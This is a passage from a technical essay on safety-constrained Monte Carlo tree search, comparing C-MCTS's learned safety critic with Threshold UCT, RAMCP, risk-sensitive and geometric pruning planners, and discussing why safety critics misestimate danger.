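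Solving the inequality for the prediction gives a threshold of $(d-C_{\text{path}})/\gamma^t$, which varies from leaf to leaf. It is 0.776 in the example. It would be 1 at the root with $C_{\text{path}}=0$, and 1.17 at a leaf ten steps down with $C_{\text{path}}=0.3$, as in the example. The same prediction can therefore fail the test near the root and pass it further down.

The path cost in the total comes from the fast planning model, in which the tree grows, while the critic was trained in a slower and more accurate simulator. For actions at the root, the whole estimate comes from the critic. Ten steps down, the first ten costs come from the planning model and omit any danger that it leaves out. In one of the test environments of Parthasarathy and colleagues, for instance, wind could push the agent off course, but the planning model had no wind. A simulated path could cross the windy squares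 at no cost, so the risk had to be included in the critic's estimate before the path reached them.

Selection, simulation and backpropagation are unchanged, so the planner still carries only reward back up the tree. Simulation can therefore correct its estimate of how useful an action is, but not its estimate of how dangerous the action is. If the critic misses a danger and a simulated path runs into it, the planner adds the cost to $C_{\text{path}}$ and prunes what lies beyond. But the action that led there stays in the tree with the same average reward, unless the accident also reduces the reward.

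### What discounting does to a budget

*Rocksample*, the main test environment for C-MCTS, illustrates how a discounted budget behaves. A rover on a seven-by-seven grid with eight rocks has 13 actions: four moves, picking up a rock, and one sensor reading for each rock. It earns 10 for each good rock and for leaving the grid on the right, and loses 10 for each bad rock. Each reading costs 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the budget is 1.

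A reading at step 0 uses the whole budget. Readings at steps 14 and 15 have a combined cost of 0.95¹⁴ + 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.95, so the rover may take both. One step earlier, the pair would cost 1.001 and exceed the limit. From step 21 the rover can take three readings in a row, and from step 59 it can take one at every step forever.

The effect does little harm in this task, because a sensible rover would wait until it was near a rock anyway. The sensor is more reliable at close range. Its probability of being right at distance $D$ is $(2^{-D/d_0}+1)/2$, where $d_0$ is a constant, so it is 100% next to the rock, 75% at distance $d_0$ and close to 50% far away. The rover also has a reason not to wait too long, because the reward shrinks at the same rate as the cost.

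The effect is more serious when the cost represents an accident. If an accident costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, a branch that is certain to end in an accident at step 59 has a discounted cost of 0.0485 and passes the test. A designer who wants late accidents to count in full needs a cost discount factor at or near 1, even if the reward discount factor is lower.

The planner also has to update the budget after each real step, because the agent searches again from its new state. Kurečka and colleagues subtract the cost of the step from the budget and divide the result by the discount factor. A Rocksample rover that starts with a budget of 1 and takes no readings for 14 steps then has a budget of 1/0.95¹⁴ = 2.05, with costs discounted from the current step. Two readings in a row now cost 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, so they fit within the budget, as they did when calculated from step 0.

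Subtracting only the incurred cost from the budget is not enough when the outcome of a step is random. Suppose the rover has an undiscounted budget of 0.1 and safely crosses the ridge, where it had a 10% chance of tipping over. It incurred no cost, so it still has 0.1, enough to try a second ridge just like the first. But a rover that attempts both has a 19% chance of tipping over. Threshold UCT, the planner of Kurečka and colleagues, therefore also deducts the predicted cost of the outcomes that did not happen. The safe crossing then uses up the whole 0.1, and the rover has to avoid the second ridge.

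The pseudocode of C-MCTS has no such update. It starts the path cost from zero at each new root and compares the total with the same $d$. Under this rule, a rover that used its whole budget on one reading would have the full budget again at the next step. The rover still stayed within its budget in the experiments, so either the code carries the accumulated cost forward or the critic's predictions were high enough to prevent an overrun. Anyone implementing the rule from the pseudocode should add an update.

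### When the ensemble disagrees

Suppose the leaf in the worked example has a fourth action with a mean prediction of 1.5 and a total of 1.65, the highest of the four. The networks' predictions for this action have a standard deviation of 0.8, above the limit of 0.5. Step 2 therefore sets the prediction aside, so step 5 never tests the action and step 6 adds it to the tree. As a result, the planner keeps this action even though it prunes one with a prediction of only 0.9.

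An experiment by Parthasarathy and colleagues suggests that the planner keeps actions that fail step 2, although they call the ones that pass "feasible". They ran the rover on the seven-by-seven grid with limits of 0.1 and 0.5, averaging over 100 runs. With 0.1, the planner ignored most of the critic's predictions, and the average cost went over the budget. With 0.5, it ignored only the predictions with the widest disagreement, the cost stayed within the budget, and there were far fewer violations. If the planner had dropped the actions it was unsure about, the tighter limit would have made the rover more cautious.

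The rule thus keeps branches that the critic is unsure about. This makes sense while the critic is still learning. The planner uses the same pruning rule to gather training data in a simulator, where accidents do no harm, and keeping unfamiliar branches leads it to explore places where data are missing. If the critic's uncertainty was unwarranted, the new data correct it. This reasoning no longer holds after deployment, because accidents are real and the critic has stopped learning. A designer can use a different limit in each phase.

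The experiment does not show whether setting predictions aside helps, because it compared two limits in one environment and did not include a planner that used every prediction. A limit of 0.5 is also half the budget, so it filters out very little. The right limit depends on the scale of the cost. Parthasarathy and colleagues used 0.2 in the windy environment, where the budget was zero.

The opposite choice is to prune every action on which the ensemble disagrees. A compromise is to add a margin to the prediction, such as one standard deviation, and compare the result with the budget. The table applies all three rules to the example leaf, with invented standard deviations and a fifth action that is probably safe but unfamiliar.

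| Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Total | Total with margin | C-MCTS rule | Prune if uncertain | Add a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.84 | keep | keep | keep |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1.02 | keep | keep | prune |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.20 | prune | prune | prune |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 2.38 | keep | prune | prune |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.98 | keep | prune | keep |

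A planner that prunes every action with an uncertain prediction removes the dangerous fourth action, but it also removes the fifth, which may be the best. It loses more potentially good actions as the number of unfamiliar situations grows, and tree search produces many of them. At the limit of 0.1 in the Rocksample experiment, where most predictions failed the agreement test, it would have pruned most of its actions and might often have had none left.

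The margin depends on both the prediction and the disagreement, so it keeps the fifth action and prunes the fourth. It also prunes the second action, whose total of 0.93 is within the budget if the critic is right. For a deployed system whose accidents do lasting damage, the margin is easier to defend than the C-MCTS rule, but it assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong.

### Where in the search to use the critic

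C-MCTS applies the critic during expansion, where pruning saves the most search effort but mistakes are hardest to undo. Searching again after the next real step may not bring a pruned action back, because the critic is fixed and gives the same prediction for the same state and action. Only changes in the path cost, the depth or the remaining budget can alter whether the action is pruned.

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in searches where a language model scores the candidate steps. Averaging more scores reduces random noise but not a bias that all the scores share. If that bias can be as large as $L$ in either direction, the proof guarantees a safe deletion only when the deleted option's true value is more than $4L$ below that of the best option, however many scores the program collects. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bias of up to 0.05 means that the gap must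 exceed 0.2.

They tested the effect on a routing puzzle, finding the shortest tour through 50 points. The program averaged 16 scores for each candidate and kept the top four. At the decisions they classed as conflicts, this removed the best continuation 64.4% of the time, and keeping six candidates still removed it 39.1% of the time. In the 24 puzzles with conflicts, the best path never survived all the inspected decisions when the program kept four candidates, and survived once when it kept six. These scores measured quality instead of danger, and the percentages leave out decisions without a conflict. Still, a safety critic has the same weakness if all its networks learned from the same unrepresentative data. Averaging their scores does not remove the error they share, and the search cannot recover a branch it pruned because of that error.

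A planner can instead use the critic at selection. The action then stays in the tree, and the program decides on each pass whether to follow it. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, built a planner of this kind for problems where the agent cannot observe its state directly, such as avoiding aircraft collisions. Its neural network has three outputs: the expected reward, the promising actions and the probability of failure. When a simulation passes through an action, the planner combines the chance $p$ of failing at once with the network's estimate $p'$ of failing later:

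$$p+\delta\,(1-p)\,p' .$$

The constant $\delta$ reduces the weight of later failures. With $p$ = 0.02, $p'$ = 0.10 and $\delta$ = 1, the result is 0.118. The planner keeps a running average of these results for each action, and in the selection phase it considers only actions whose average is below a threshold.

An action's average risk estimate can rise or fall as simulations accumulate, so the planner may reject an action that looked safe at first. If the threshold applied at selection is fixed, a rejected action gets no more visits and its average cannot fall, which makes a false alarm almost as permanent as it would be with pruning at expansion. Moss and colleagues instead adjust the threshold during the search, with a separate value at each node. If a node's threshold rises far enough, the planner starts visiting the rejected action again and updating its average.

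Threshold UCT, also from 2024, goes further and has no safe or unsafe label for single actions. At each node it stores a curve of the best reward available for each level of expected cost, and every simulation through the node updates the curve. For the rover at the fork, the curve runs from the detour, with a cost of 0 and a reward of 54.5, to the ridge, with 0.1 and 73.5. The planner takes the two corners of the curve on either side of the budget and mixes their actions so that the expected cost equals the budget. The share of the costlier action is

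$$\frac{d-c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}}-c_{\text{low}}}=\frac{0.05-0}{0.1-0}=0.5 ,$$

which is the coin toss that earns 64, and which pruning rules out.

Threshold UCT is also lenient toward new branches. It adds a zero-cost point to the curve of each new leaf, in case the first simulation was unlucky. Unlike the leniency in C-MCTS, this is provisional, since later visits replace the point with simulated results. Threshold UCT needs more computing time per simulation than RAMCP, a simpler planner. On small grid maps, it ran about 324 simulations per decision in the time RAMCP took to run 2,580. Because all its cost estimates come from simulations, Threshold UCT also cannot detect a danger that the planning model leaves out.

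RAMCP, which Chatterjee and colleagues introduced in 2018, considers cost only at the final choice of action. It searches for reward alone, then solves a linear program over the finished tree to find the most rewarding plan within the budget. Because it discards no branches during the search, it can use the whole tree to judge danger. But the search favours rewarding branches, so the safe ones may have received few visits. In Kurečka and colleagues' experiments on large maps with a budget above zero, RAMCP kept within the budget in at most half of the configurations, compared with 80% to 100% for Threshold UCT. A safety critic used only at the final choice would also have too few well-explored safe plans to choose from.

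Whether to prune at expansion or at selection depends mainly on whether the planning model contains the hazards. If it does, filtering at selection lets the simulations correct the critic. If it doesn't, more simulations may make a dangerous action look safer, because each one that ends well lowers the running average of the action's estimated danger. Pruning at expansion is better in that case because it relies on what the critic learned in the training simulator. A planner could also do both, pruning only actions far above the budget at expansion and leaving the doubtful ones to selection.

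### Planners since C-MCTS

Newer planners share the aim of C-MCTS but use different methods. In *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025) present two planners as improvements on constrained tree search, including planners with an offline critic. Both limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. For the rover on the ridge, the average cost is 0.1, but the average over the worst 10% of trips is 1, because the rover tips over in all of them. If the rover chooses between the two routes by coin toss, the average over the worst 10% is 0.5. A limit on the conditional value at risk can rule out both plans when the same limit on the average cost would allow them.

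Their first planner, CVaR-MCTS, prunes nothing. It acts at selection and returns to a multiplier λ that puts a price on risk. With a single cost, the score of an action is

$$U(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\beta_R\,w-\lambda_s\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a)+\beta_C\,w-B_s\big),\qquad w=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}} .$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward, $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ is the estimated tail cost, $B_s$ is the remaining budget and $N$ is the number of visits. The term $w$ is large for actions the search has rarely tried. It adds a bonus to the reward, as in ordinary UCT, but it also raises the estimated risk, which counts against the action. With $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ both set to √2, the value used in the proofs, the two effects cancel when λ is 1. When λ is greater than 1, the search favors actions it has already tried, which is cautious but may leave a safe alternative unexplored.

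The second planner, W-MCTS, adds a further margin to the estimated risk to allow for errors in the planning model. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a state with 100 visits has a tenth of the margin of a state with one. Missing data therefore make an action look more dangerous, which is the reverse of the C-MCTS rule. The formula is flawed, however, because the margin depends on the visits to the state, so it is the same for every action there and cannot change which of them scores highest. It can only have an effect through λ. One of the proofs uses the visits to each action instead, which may be what Zhang and colleagues intended.

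They tested both planners in four simulated traffic scenes. On the motorway, W-MCTS had an average reward of 0.84 and an average cost of 0.15, against 0.54 and 0.45 for a competitor labelled "C-MCTS". It is unclear which algorithm that was, because the paper uses the name for constrained tree search in general. It also credits the offline safety critic to an earlier planner by Lee and colleagues, but that planner tunes a multiplier during the search and has no such critic. The figures are therefore weak evidence on whether filtering at selection is better than pruning with a critic.

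Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, drop the budget altogether. Their planner minimises a single cost, but it replaces the average at each node with the *entropic risk measure*,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta z}\big],$$

where $z$ is the total cost and a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. For the ridge, the measure is close to the plain average of 0.1 when β is near zero, 0.16 when β is 1 and 0.55 when β is 5. Santos and colleagues prove that the search converges to the best value of this measure, a guarantee that C-MCTS lacks because a false alarm can remove the best plan for good. Caution makes the search slower, though. For a single decision, their bound on the error grows with $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible cost. With $R$ = 1, that factor is about 7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 5.

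Both groups drop the learned critic and estimate risk from the search's own simulations. The planner can then update its risk estimate at every visit, but the estimate depends on the planning model. This approach is particularly likely to miss rare accidents. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 tries and the search simulates it 200 times, there is an 82% chance that no simulation shows the disaster. A critic trained beforehand on staged or simulated accidents can still recognise the danger if its training data included it.

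## What pruning gains in safety and search effort

A planner with nine actions at each step has 9⁶ = 531,441 possible sequences of six actions. If a safety critic removes three of the nine actions at every step, 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences remain, about one eleventh as many. If the planner has enough time for 531,441 sequences, it could then look about 7.4 steps ahead instead of six, since $6^{7.36}\approx 531{,}441$. The gain in depth is modest because each extra step still multiplies the number of sequences by six.

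Pruning saves more search effort when it removes a larger share of the actions. In Rocksample on a seven-by-seven grid, the rover has 13 actions, eight of which are sensor readings. Once the rover has used all its allowed readings, the critic should reject those eight actions. The number of six-step sequences then falls from 4,826,809 to 15,625, and the effort previously needed to search six steps ahead is enough to search 9.6 steps ahead.

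Real searches save less than this because MCTS never tries every sequence, and UCT already gives few simulations to actions that earn little reward. Pruning therefore saves most where a dangerous action is also rewarding, as on the ridge in the rover example, because UCT would otherwise keep choosing it. The share of unsafe actions varies from place to place, and on open ground there may be nothing to prune. Each call to the critic also takes time that the planner could have spent on simulations.

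### C-MCTS against a planner that tunes a penalty

Parthasarathy and colleagues measured the gain from pruning in experiments first published in 2023 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. They ran the Rocksample task, which has a budget of 1 for sensor readings, on grids of several sizes, with 100 episodes per setting.

The main baseline for C-MCTS was Cost-Constrained Monte Carlo Planning (CC-MCP), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. CC-MCP penalizes cost with a weight λ instead of pruning branches. It adjusts λ after every simulation by comparing the estimated cost at the root with the budget, so it has to find the right λ and the best plan at the same time. The table gives the average discounted reward when CC-MCP ran 2²⁰ (1,048,576) planning iterations per decision and C-MCTS ran 2¹⁰ (1,024).

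| Grid | Rocks | CC-MCP, 2²⁰ iterations | C-MCTS, 2¹⁰ iterations | Advantage of C-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 7 | 13.72 | 13.93 | 2% |
| 7 × 7 | 8 | 9.83 | 11.0 | 12% |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 5.26 | 7.14 | 36% |

On another grid, 15 × 15 with 15 rocks, C-MCTS earned 14.29 with only 256 iterations, a level CC-MCP did not reach.

C-MCTS was also safer. Its average cost stayed below the budget but closer to it than CC-MCP's, and fewer of its episodes exceeded it. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the difference to CC-MCP's noisy Monte Carlo cost estimates, which made that planner too cautious.

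The experiment also included a third planner, ordinary MCTS with λ fixed in advance at its best value. It achieved more reward than CC-MCP and about as much as C-MCTS, although C-MCTS did better in some settings, such as the 11 × 11 grid. Most of C-MCTS's gain in reward over CC-MCP therefore seems to come from setting the trade-off between reward and cost before the search begins, which does not require pruning.

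The gain in safety is easier to credit to pruning. Ordinary MCTS with the fixed λ kept its average cost close to the budget but exceeded the budget in many individual episodes. A penalty on cost can allow this because it controls only the average, as in the rover's coin toss between two routes. C-MCTS checks the predicted total cost of each branch, so it would normally reject a reading that takes the branch over the budget.

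With the same number of iterations, C-MCTS searched more narrowly and built the deepest trees, as the branching arithmetic predicts. CC-MCP also built deep trees on the 11 × 11 grid but earned little reward, so depth alone does not make a search good. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that CC-MCP's λ had become stuck at a poor value, which would have led it to search deeply along the wrong plans.

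### Iterations, seconds and training

Needing 1,024 times fewer iterations may not make C-MCTS 1,024 times faster, because it and CC-MCP do different work in each iteration. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the work in each phase rather than run times, since they wrote C-MCTS in Python and CC-MCP was in C++, a much faster language. CC-MCP does more during selection and carries both reward and cost back up the tree. C-MCTS carries back only reward, but it has to call the critic at every expansion. The simulation phase takes the same amount of computation in both.

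Each call to the critic runs every network in the ensemble on every action at the leaf. With five networks and 13 actions, that would be 65 predictions, which a graphics processor can compute together. C-MCTS is still faster overall if one of its iterations takes less than 1,024 times as long as one of CC-MCP's. For instance, if CC-MCP needed 5 microseconds per iteration, it would take 5.2 seconds per decision, and C-MCTS would be faster if its iterations took less than 5.1 milliseconds each. Small networks usually run well within that time, so C-MCTS is probably faster, but by a much smaller factor than 1,024.

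The factor of 1,024 also doesn't measure the effect of pruning. Ordinary MCTS with the fixed λ and no critic earned similar rewards to C-MCTS, so most of the saving probably comes from not having to tune λ during the search. Measuring the effect directly would require running C-MCTS with and without pruning, at the same λ and for the same number of seconds.

The iteration counts also exclude the critic's training. Before C-MCTS makes its first real decision, it has to gather episodes in the training simulator at 512 or 1,024 planning iterations per decision, train the ensemble, test it and often repeat the cycle. Parthasarathy and colleagues did this on a single four-core processor but give no total time. If training took 1,000 episodes of 30 decisions each, it would use about 31 million iterations, as many as CC-MCP uses for 29 decisions. At that rate, C-MCTS would soon save more computation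 than its training used, even if the simulator were many times slower than the planning model. The critic would need retraining after a change to the environment, and perhaps after a change to the budget, whereas CC-MCP can start on a new problem at once.

### When the planning model leaves out a danger

Parthasarathy and colleagues designed a second environment, *Safe Gridworld*, to test what happens when the planning model is wrong. An agent starts near the bottom left of an eight-by-eight grid and has to reach the top right corner. It has nine actions and can go around a group of unsafe squares either along the top or up the right-hand side. Entering an unsafe square has a cost of 1, and the cost budget is zero. On eight squares near the top, wind pushes the agent down one square with a probability of 0.3, whatever action it chooses. The training simulator uses a probability of 0.25, and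 the planning model has no wind.

CC-MCP used both routes, which would have been the best behaviour without wind, and the wind blew some of its agents into unsafe squares. C-MCTS kept to the two right-hand columns and had no violations in 100 episodes, even though it ran only 512 iterations per decision against CC-MCP's 1,048,576. (How much 100 episodes can prove is a separate question.)

More iterations could not have helped CC-MCP, because its planning model had no wind to push the agent off the top route. The critic in C-MCTS was trained in a simulator that included the wind, and CC-MCP never used that simulator. The experiment therefore changed both the planner and the information available to it. The information probably accounts for nearly all of the difference, because a critic trained on the windless model would not have led C-MCTS to avoid the top route.

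A fairer baseline would have been CC-MCP with the training simulator as its planning model and fewer iterations to offset the simulator's slower speed. Parthasarathy and colleagues assume that the accurate simulator is too slow to use while the agent is deciding. But even a few simulations would have been enough to detect this danger, because if a gust has a probability of 0.25 on each visit to a windy square, the chance of seeing none in 20 visits is 0.3%. The critic would have a clearer advantage with dangers too rare to appear in the simulations for a single decision.

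The zero budget also made the test easy in one respect. It allowed no real chance of entering an unsafe square, so the critic only had to distinguish some risk from none. Setting the wind to 0.25 instead of 0.3 in the training simulator therefore made no difference.

Errors in the training simulator matter more when the budget is above zero, because the critic then has to predict the amount of cost accurately. In the Rocksample test described earlier, for example, a training simulator that greatly overstated the sensor's accuracy made the rover less safe. Parthasarathy and colleagues explain that the critic had learned to rely too heavily on the sensor. If one reading usually settles whether a rock is good, the rover needs few further readings and the predicted cost is low. With a worse sensor, the rover may have to check again, which raises the cost above the prediction. The critic can therefore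 correct the planning model only as far as the training simulator is accurate.

There is little outside evidence on C-MCTS. Zhang and colleagues tested a planner labelled "C-MCTS", whose design is unclear, in four traffic scenes. It had a higher average reward than plain MCTS (0.52 to 0.54 against about 0.41) and a lower average cost (0.45 to 0.47 against 0.57 to 0.59). These results fit the claim that constraints can improve both safety and reward.

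### Keeping the whole trade-off in the tree

Threshold UCT stores curves of reward against cost in the search tree, has no critic and needs no training. Kurečka and colleagues compared it with Lee and colleagues' algorithm, which they call by its original name, CC-POMCP. They wrote all the planners in one C++ framework and gave them roughly the same time per decision, so this comparison tests efficiency better than the iteration counts for C-MCTS do.

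Kurečka and colleagues used three tasks. In *Avoid*, a robot collects gold on a grid with traps that may destroy it. In *SoftAvoid*, stepping on a trap adds a small fixed cost and the robot carries on. In *Manhattan*, a vehicle accepts maintenance jobs on a map of 250 road junctions, earns 1 for each completed job and incurs a cost of 0.1 if it arrives late. They varied the maps, budgets and other settings and ran each configuration 300 times. The table shows the share of configurations in which the average cost was within the budget, and the number of simulations per decision.

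| Task | Time per decision | Within budget, CC-POMCP | Within budget, Threshold UCT | Simulations, CC-POMCP | Simulations, Threshold UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 10 ms | 58% | 75% | 954 | 324 |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 10 ms | 92% | 96% | 874 | 268 |
| Avoid, large maps | 50 ms | 77% | 76% | 2,634 | 1,017 |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 50 ms | 91% | 81% | 2,587 | 1,041 |
| Manhattan | 500 ms | 94% | 75% | 349 | 387 |

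Threshold UCT was safer than CC-POMCP on the small maps, although it had time for only about a third as many simulations. CC-POMCP stayed within the budget more often on all three larger tasks, though by only one percentage point in Avoid. It did so mainly by being extremely cautious. In Manhattan, it refused almost all the maintenance jobs, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much.

The strict test used in the table also puts Threshold UCT at a disadvantage. The planner targets an expected cost equal to the budget, so even when it hits that target exactly, chance alone will put the measured average slightly over budget in about half the configurations. Kurečka and colleagues therefore also counted the configurations in which a statistical test ruled out an expected cost more than 0.05 over the budget. Threshold UCT passed this test in all the Manhattan configurations and in 94% of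 the Avoid configurations on large maps.

Their analysis also found a flaw in CC-POMCP unrelated to pruning. Its update ignores the predicted cost of outcomes that did not happen, so it makes the same budget error as the rover that attempts a second ridge. In an example with a budget of 0.5, this error raises the expected cost to 0.75. Some of CC-POMCP's poor results may come from this error and from the slow tuning of λ, so outperforming it is weak evidence that a planner needs a learned critic.

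If some policy can meet the budget, Threshold UCT is also guaranteed, with enough simulations, to exceed the budget by at most an arbitrarily small amount in expected cost. The guarantee assumes that the simulations represent the real environment, so it would not have covered the wind in Safe Gridworld. Kurečka and colleagues did not test C-MCTS, and the two planners were not tested on any of the same tasks. Both earned more reward than the 2018 algorithm, but this does not show which is better.

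### Pruning by geometry

A planner can prune without learning anything when a formula can identify the dangerous actions. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Velocity Obstacles* (Bonanni, Meli and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simulated robot crossing a 10 × 10 metre area with 40 moving obstacles. A *velocity obstacle* is the set of velocities that would make the robot collide with something. The robot has data on each obstacle's position and top speed but not its direction.

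In this set-up, the robot has a radius of 0.3 metres and a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. Each obstacle has a radius of 0.2 metres and moves at up to 0.2 metres per second, and each step lasts one second. The planner adds the two radii and the distance the obstacle can cover in one step, for a total of 0.7 metres. If the robot's centre is less than 0.7 metres from the obstacle's, no direction is certain to be safe, so the robot stops. If the distance is more than 1 metre, the robot cannot get within 0.7 metres of the obstacle's current position in one step, so the planner prunes nothing.

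Between these distances, the planner draws the two tangents from the robot to a circle of radius 0.7 metres around the obstacle and removes every direction between them. For an obstacle 0.9 metres away, the angle between the tangents is

$$2\arcsin\frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx 102^\circ .$$

The robot can turn up to about 109° either way in one step, so a single obstacle straight ahead rules out almost half of its directions. This is a large reduction for a planner with 60 actions (five speeds in each of 12 directions).

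Bonanni and colleagues ran 50 tests at each of several search sizes, from 10 to 400 simulations per decision. With pruning in the tree, the robot never collided, even with 10 simulations, and it reached its goal within 100 steps in about 80% of the tests. Plain MCTS collided more often as the number of simulations fell, and its success rate dropped to around 20%. A simple planner that used the same geometry but did not search ahead also had no collisions and reached the goal in 70% of the tests. The geometry alone was therefore enough to prevent collisions, and the tree search helped the robot reach its goal more often. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for C-MCTS, which would use the critic to filter actions without a tree search.

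In Bonanni and colleagues' tests, plain MCTS needed at least 100 simulations to perform well, which took 0.2 seconds per decision. With pruning, 10 simulations were enough for a high reward and took about 0.02 seconds. Checking the geometry in the tree added little time, but checking it in the simulation phase as well made each decision much slower. It also lowered the success rate to under 70%, because the robot chose to stand still more often.

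The method protects only against collisions caused by the robot's own movements during the next step. A moving obstacle can still hit a robot that has stopped, and the calculation fails if the sensors miss an obstacle or if planning takes longer than a step. Caution can also keep a robot from reaching its goal in time. None of the tests with pruning in the tree ended in a collision, so the robots that failed to reach the goal presumably ran out of time.

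### Which planner suits which problem

Bonanni and colleagues did not test a learned critic either, so the choice among these planners depends mainly on what the designer knows about the danger. A geometric rule works best when positions and speeds determine whether an action is safe. It needs no recorded accidents, and an engineer can check it by hand. It is no use for a cost such as too many sensor readings, and it would not have accounted for the wind in Safe Gridworld unless someone had added it to the formula.

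Threshold UCT suits problems in which the planning model already includes the dangers and the budget limits an average, such as the average cost of late jobs in Manhattan. The designer can change the budget without training anything. The method is less suitable when a single accident would be a disaster, because it is designed to use up the budget and may do so by sometimes choosing the dangerous action.

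Training a critic for C-MCTS is worthwhile when the fast planning model leaves out a danger that a slower simulator includes, and when the system will make enough decisions to justify the training. A robot could combine the two kinds of pruning, using geometry to rule out immediate collisions and a critic to rule out actions whose dangers take longer to develop. The critic would then need fewer examples of collisions, and its errors could not restore an action that the geometric check had removed.

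## Why critics overestimate danger, and what over-pruning costs

Pruning saves search effort only if the planner discards the right branches. If it discards too many safe ones, it may be left with a poor route or none. This can happen even if nobody intended the critic to be cautious. Some causes lie in the training data, and others in how the planner applies the critic's predictions.

### Whose future the critic predicts

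A critic's estimate for an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, a walking robot might take a short, cautious step on loose gravel. After that step, a careless policy falls 40% of the time because of how it keeps walking, while a careful policy falls 1% of the time. If the planner prunes actions whose estimated probability of a fall is above 0.1, it prunes the step when the critic learned from the careless policy and keeps it when the critic learned from the careful one. Each estimate is correct for the policy the critic learned from.

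If the data mix runs from both policies, with a share $f$ from the careless one, the estimate is 0.01 + 0.39$f$, which exceeds 0.1 once $f$ is above 23%. Most training data contain careless runs, because an agent falls often while it is still learning, and those falls supply the examples of danger.

Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) described how a critic needs violations to learn from, but the reckless policies that produce them also make cautious actions look unsafe. In SQRL, they addressed this by filtering the agent's actions with the current critic while gathering data. The filter sets the probability of every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. After a cautious action, the agent then continues with actions the critic accepts, so the outcome better reflects how dangerous that action is for an agent that always uses the filter.

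However, SQRL's training targets still use the unrestricted policy's next action, which probably reintroduces some of the pessimism. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared SQRL with and without online training of the critic on the simulated Minitaur robot. Online training led to much more reward in the second phase, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

The further ahead a critic predicts, the more its estimate depends on later behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* tested several horizons on a simulated four-legged robot. Its critic predicts whether the robot will fall within a fixed number of steps, and a safety layer adjusts the robot's actions when the critic predicts a fall. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic became too cautious, the safety layer intervened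 more often and the robot earned less reward. The paper attributes this to noisier labels and overfitting to the training conditions.

The mix of training examples can also inflate the estimates. Falls become rare as the robot improves, so the training program draws 80% of each batch from a separate store of unsafe examples. This keeps the critic able to recognize unsafe states, but it also makes them appear more common than they are. Suppose 5% of the recorded states are unsafe, and one kind of state leads to a fall 1% of the time. Drawing batches this way makes unsafe examples 16 times as common as in the recorded data and safe ones about a fifth as common. A critic trained only to classify these examples would estimate the risk in that state at 43%.

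A faulty model can cause false alarms too. In one version of the system, the critic evaluated the next state predicted by a simulator instead of the action itself. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted safety at one point fell to about 0.5, although the state the robot reached scored close to 1. The safety layer then corrected the action unnecessarily. The version that evaluated actions directly handled pushes better, but did worse when large random errors often disturbed the robot's actions.

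### Caution by design

Many training methods instead make critics underestimate danger, so some researchers add caution deliberately. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* how this happens when a method trains the critic on the lowest predicted cost among the next actions. Random errors then don't cancel out, because the lowest estimate is often one that is too low by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.10 and each estimate is off by 0.05 in a random direction. The lower estimate is 0.05 three times in four and 0.15 otherwise, so it averages 0.075.

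Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates in two established algorithms with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) also names biased cost estimates as a cause of violations, specifically in methods that learn from stored data.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) argues that errors in cost matter more than errors in reward. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, so an error that affects them all equally does no harm. But a cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because the program compares it with a fixed budget. Overestimating every cost by 0.05 leaves the ranking unchanged but can push safe actions over the budget.

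Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), the 2020 method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, guards against underestimates by adding two terms to the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the store of recorded transitions, π is the current policy and $y$ is the usual one-step target. Training minimizes the whole expression. The first term has a minus sign, so it raises the predicted danger of the actions the current policy would choose in the recorded states. The second term lowers the predicted danger of the recorded actions. The third is the squared error, which keeps the predictions close to the targets. The constant α controls the strength of the first two terms.

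If the critic were a table with a separate value for each state and action, the loss would be smallest at

$$Q_c(s,a)=y+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the records for that state. An action that the policy now chooses twice as often as the records contain it gets α added to its estimate. If the two shares are equal, nothing changes. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the adjustment is never negative, so the critic overestimates danger for that policy as a whole.

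This critic does not overestimate the danger of every action. If the policy chooses an action half as often as it appears in the records, the action's danger estimate falls by α/2. This matters little for a filter that checks only the policy's proposals. But a tree search tests every action at a leaf, including those the policy now avoids, so this critic could make the search less cautious about them.

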